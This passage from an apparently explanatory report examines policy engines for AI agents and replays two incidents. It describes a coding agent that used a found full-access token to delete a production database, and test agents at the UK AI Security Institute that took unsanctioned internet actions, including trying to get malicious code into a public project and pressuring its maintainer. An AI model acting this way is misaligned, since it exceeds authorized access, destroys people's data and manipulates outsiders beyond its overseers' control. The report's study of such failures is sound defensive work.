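None of these studies removes each of the seven inputs in turn. A company could do part of this itself by rerunning logged calls through its policy engine with one attribute missing. It would learn which decisions change, but not what the agent would have done after a different decision.

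### Delay and approvals

Fixed rules add very little delay, as in aiAuthZ, and Ravindran and Deochake call their logic solver's delay negligible. Looking up current attributes or asking a language model can take longer. For each decision, ToolGuardian's language-model version processed about 2,700 tokens (fragments of words) and wrote about 590 more. For ticket 812, the company would pay for that twice, for call A and call B. AIRGuard's main results don't include delay or the number of questions to the user.

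Writing the rules takes far more time than evaluating them. Ravindran and Deochake spent most of their effort defining terms, writing rules and exceptions, and checking the decisions. A company has to do this work again whenever it adds a tool or changes a process.

Of the three, only Progent gives a figure for approvals. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule updates would need one, which they consider a small burden. But the burden on Mia depends on how many updates each ticket involves. If each ticket involved ten, she would receive an average of 60 approval requests for every 100 tickets.

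No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every looser rule. That result depends on the reviewer paying attention, and most of Anthropic's paid testers did not.

### Can a company rely on these results?

AIRGuard, ToolGuardian and Progent all report tests run by their own developers. Four of AIRGuard's five developers also helped create AgentTrap. The results may still be right, but a team knows how to configure its own system and may unintentionally configure a competitor's less well. Independent tests on DTAP-150 would be more convincing than further tests by a system's own developers.

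The tasks are also synthetic. A simulated mailbox lacks the mislabeled invoices, duplicate accounts and forgotten tokens that a real company may have. Most of the attacks were not adapted to the defense, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

Real incidents show some of what the benchmarks leave out. After an incident, it is easy to write a rule that would have stopped it, so it matters whether the company could reasonably have had that rule, and the facts needed to apply it, beforehand.

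### The Railway deletion

The deletion at Railway that Ernstberger cites happened on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The customer was PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. There are two first-hand accounts: a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), and Railway's response, written by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together, they establish this sequence:

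1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch.
2. It looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a local file.
3. It used the token to request the deletion of a volume, a storage disk, that held production data.
4. Railway's programming interface (API) accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

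Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. According to Abdelwahab, the token gave access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known that a token created for routine domain operations could delete production data.

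Crane posted that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them appear unavailable and that Railway later recovered all the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The agent also wrote an explanation afterwards, which Crane calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. The token, the request and the deletion do not depend on that text, and they are enough to replay the decision:

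| Input | Facts at the time | Could it have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The API received a token, not the agent's identity | Yes, with a separate identity and a rule against deletions by agents |
| Delegated user | The token belonged to an account with full access | No |
| Resource | A production volume, although the task was in staging | Yes |
| Action | Immediate deletion | Yes |
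| Intent | A routine staging task | Yes, with a record of the task |
| Session state | A credential problem, then a search for another token | Yes, if the check could see these steps |
| Risk signals | A large loss that the API could not undo | Yes |

The API was an enforcement point, but it checked only whether the token was valid and covered the deletion. A gateway for the agent's registered tools might not have helped, because the agent sent the request directly from a command line.

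The resource would have been the simplest input to check. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, and Railway would not have needed to know anything about the agent or its task. Railway could also have refused the deletion based on intent, but only if PocketOS had recorded the task and Railway had received that record.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a person could undo a mistake there. Railway has since extended this delay to the API. The change makes an improper deletion much less harmful, whether the caller is an agent or a person, but it doesn't help the policy engine detect one.

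### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

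The 19 actions were connected, and most came from one agent's sustained activity, so they are not independent failures. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

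AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. The agents did not break out of their isolated machines. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the result a failure of authority rather than containment, because the agents could do more than AISI intended to authorize.

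| Input | Facts at the time | Could it have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Models that AISI had chosen to test | Hardly, unless AISI excluded them from the test |
| Delegated user | AISI, which could authorize attacks on its own test network only | Yes |
| Resource | Outside people and projects | Yes |
| Action | Contacting people and publishing code, not just downloading tools | Yes |
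| Intent | Solve the simulated challenge | Yes, with explicit limits |
| Session state | Earlier contact with outsiders, including in other runs | Yes, for later actions |
| Risk signals | Unusual outgoing traffic | Yes, with live monitoring |

No enforcement point compared each internet request with the scope of the test. General security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer's review did act as a barrier, but the project under attack provided it, not AISI.

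The prompt alone would have been an unreliable source for what the agents were intended to do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The agents also weren't specifically told to avoid deceiving people. AISI would have had to take the limits from the test's design and enforce them separately.

Session state would have needed to cover more than one run, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A record that started empty with each run would not have shown that connection.

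The resource and the action would again have been the easiest inputs to use. AISI could have permitted downloads from approved sources and blocked the agents from sending messages, creating accounts and publishing code. It is now building finer network controls for these tests and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. AISI is still investigating when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, but a rule about permitted destinations would work regardless.
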